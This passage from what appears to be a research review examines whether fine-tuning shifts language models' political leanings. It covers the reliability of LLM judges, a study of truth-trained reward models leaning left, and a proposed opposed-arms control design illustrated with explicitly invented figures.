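| Gemma-3-27B, centrist persona | 21% | 64% |
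| Gemma-3-1B, no persona | 79% | 50% |

With the centrist persona, the large model gave milder answers that were still mostly left-leaning. The small model gave strong answers in no consistent direction, so its central position on the compass doesn't make it a centrist. Taking these two measures of Mistral before and after training on scientific papers would show whether it had changed its positions or stopped responding to what the statements said.

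### Language models as judges

The Political Compass Test has its own scoring formula, but many experiments use a language model to judge free-text answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral only 61% to 72% of the time. Fu and colleagues compared the average score of three judges with human ratings of 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.63. They had deliberately chosen a type of answer on which the judges agreed least.

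Judges can agree closely and still be inaccurate. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91), but they did not place a deliberately balanced answer at the centre of the scale.

If the judge makes this error equally before and after training, subtracting the earlier score from the later one removes it. The error matters if fine-tuning changes the type of answer, for example from a balanced summary to a blunt opinion, and the judge misjudges one type more than the other. Chen and colleagues reduce this concern for their results by using a second judge, and Graham and colleagues do so by using a multiple-choice test.

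### Training on truthfulness

Neutral data might also push a model consistently to one side. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which developers use to score text when training assistants. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, separately on four sources of paired true and false statements: a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers, facts from Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts written by language models.

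The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic. The left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of source and model size. The larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible causes of the lean. Political content made up about 2% of one source and less than 1% of the others, and they removed what they found before training. They also trained a simple model that considers only sequences of up to three words, to see whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style. A shared style could explain the lean for the facts written by language models but not for the other three sources, and they leave the cause open.

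The truth-trained models leaned left on climate change, renewable energy and labour unions, but right on taxation and the death penalty. Training for truthfulness could favour one side on climate change, where some of the disagreement is factual, but facts alone don't settle whether the death penalty is right. Imitating a scientist or teacher doesn't explain the pattern well either, because such a speaker would probably be sceptical of the death penalty.

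Fulay and colleagues also don't control for the effect of training itself. A new reward model has no meaningful scores before training, so the lean wasn't measured as a change from a baseline, and they leave comparisons with other training objectives to future work. One simple control would be to train the same models to prefer the false statements. If those models leaned right, the original lean would depend on training the models to prefer true statements. If they also leaned left, it would more likely come from Pythia or the training procedure.

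There appears to be no direct reply to the study. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the related argument that the goals of alignment training rest on moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. This might help explain a general left lean, but not the exceptions on taxation and the death penalty.

### The opposed-arms test

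A model trained to prefer falsehoods would provide the opposed training arm that Fulay and colleagues' study lacks. The invented results below show three possible outcomes of a test with opposed arms, with positive numbers for shifts to the right:

| Right-slanted copy | Left-slanted copy | Shift common to both | Effect of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
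| +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.20 |

The slant explains none of the shift in the first case, all of it in the second, and part of it in the third, where the rest is a side effect of training. A researcher who trained only the right-slanted copy there would see a shift of +0.30 and overestimate the effect of the slant by half.

The calculation assumes that training disturbs both copies equally. This may not be true if one slant is much further from the model's original answers, because the copy trained on that slant has more to learn. A floor or ceiling on the scale can also make the two shifts look unequal. Researchers should ideally train several copies on each dataset, since copies trained on the same data can differ by chance. Training another copy on balanced answers would also help, although the effect of such answers isn't always neutral. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on balanced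 economics answers, it moved slightly to the right.

If one copy of a model is fine-tuned on free-market answers and another on socialist ones, and their politics shift in opposite directions, the political content of the data must have affected them. But this result can't show whether the copies learned a value or a persona, because the two sets of answers differ both in the principle they express and in the sort of person who would write them.

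Experiments with openly slanted data generally pass the test, including Chen and colleagues' with GPT-3.5 and Weeber and colleagues' in five languages. Graham and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on economics answers with the opposite slant to the free-market ones. The two copies moved in opposite directions on most topics, and their answers to non-political control questions barely changed. The results for Llama-2-7B are less clear because its immigration training had side effects.

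The evidence that identity cues cause political shifts is weaker. Terry's two sports-trained copies shifted in similar ways, so the choice of region explains little. The models that stopped describing themselves as AIs had no counterpart trained on the opposite cue, and neither did the copy of GPT-4.1 that Woodruff trained on Trump-style text. Woodruff also trained a copy on the original essay, which makes it unlikely that the topic of evolution caused the authoritarian shift. But the Trump-style text was probably further from GPT-4.1's usual prose, so learning it may have disrupted the model more. Training another copy on the same excerpts, rewritten in the style of an equally recognisable left-wing politician, would provide the missing comparison.
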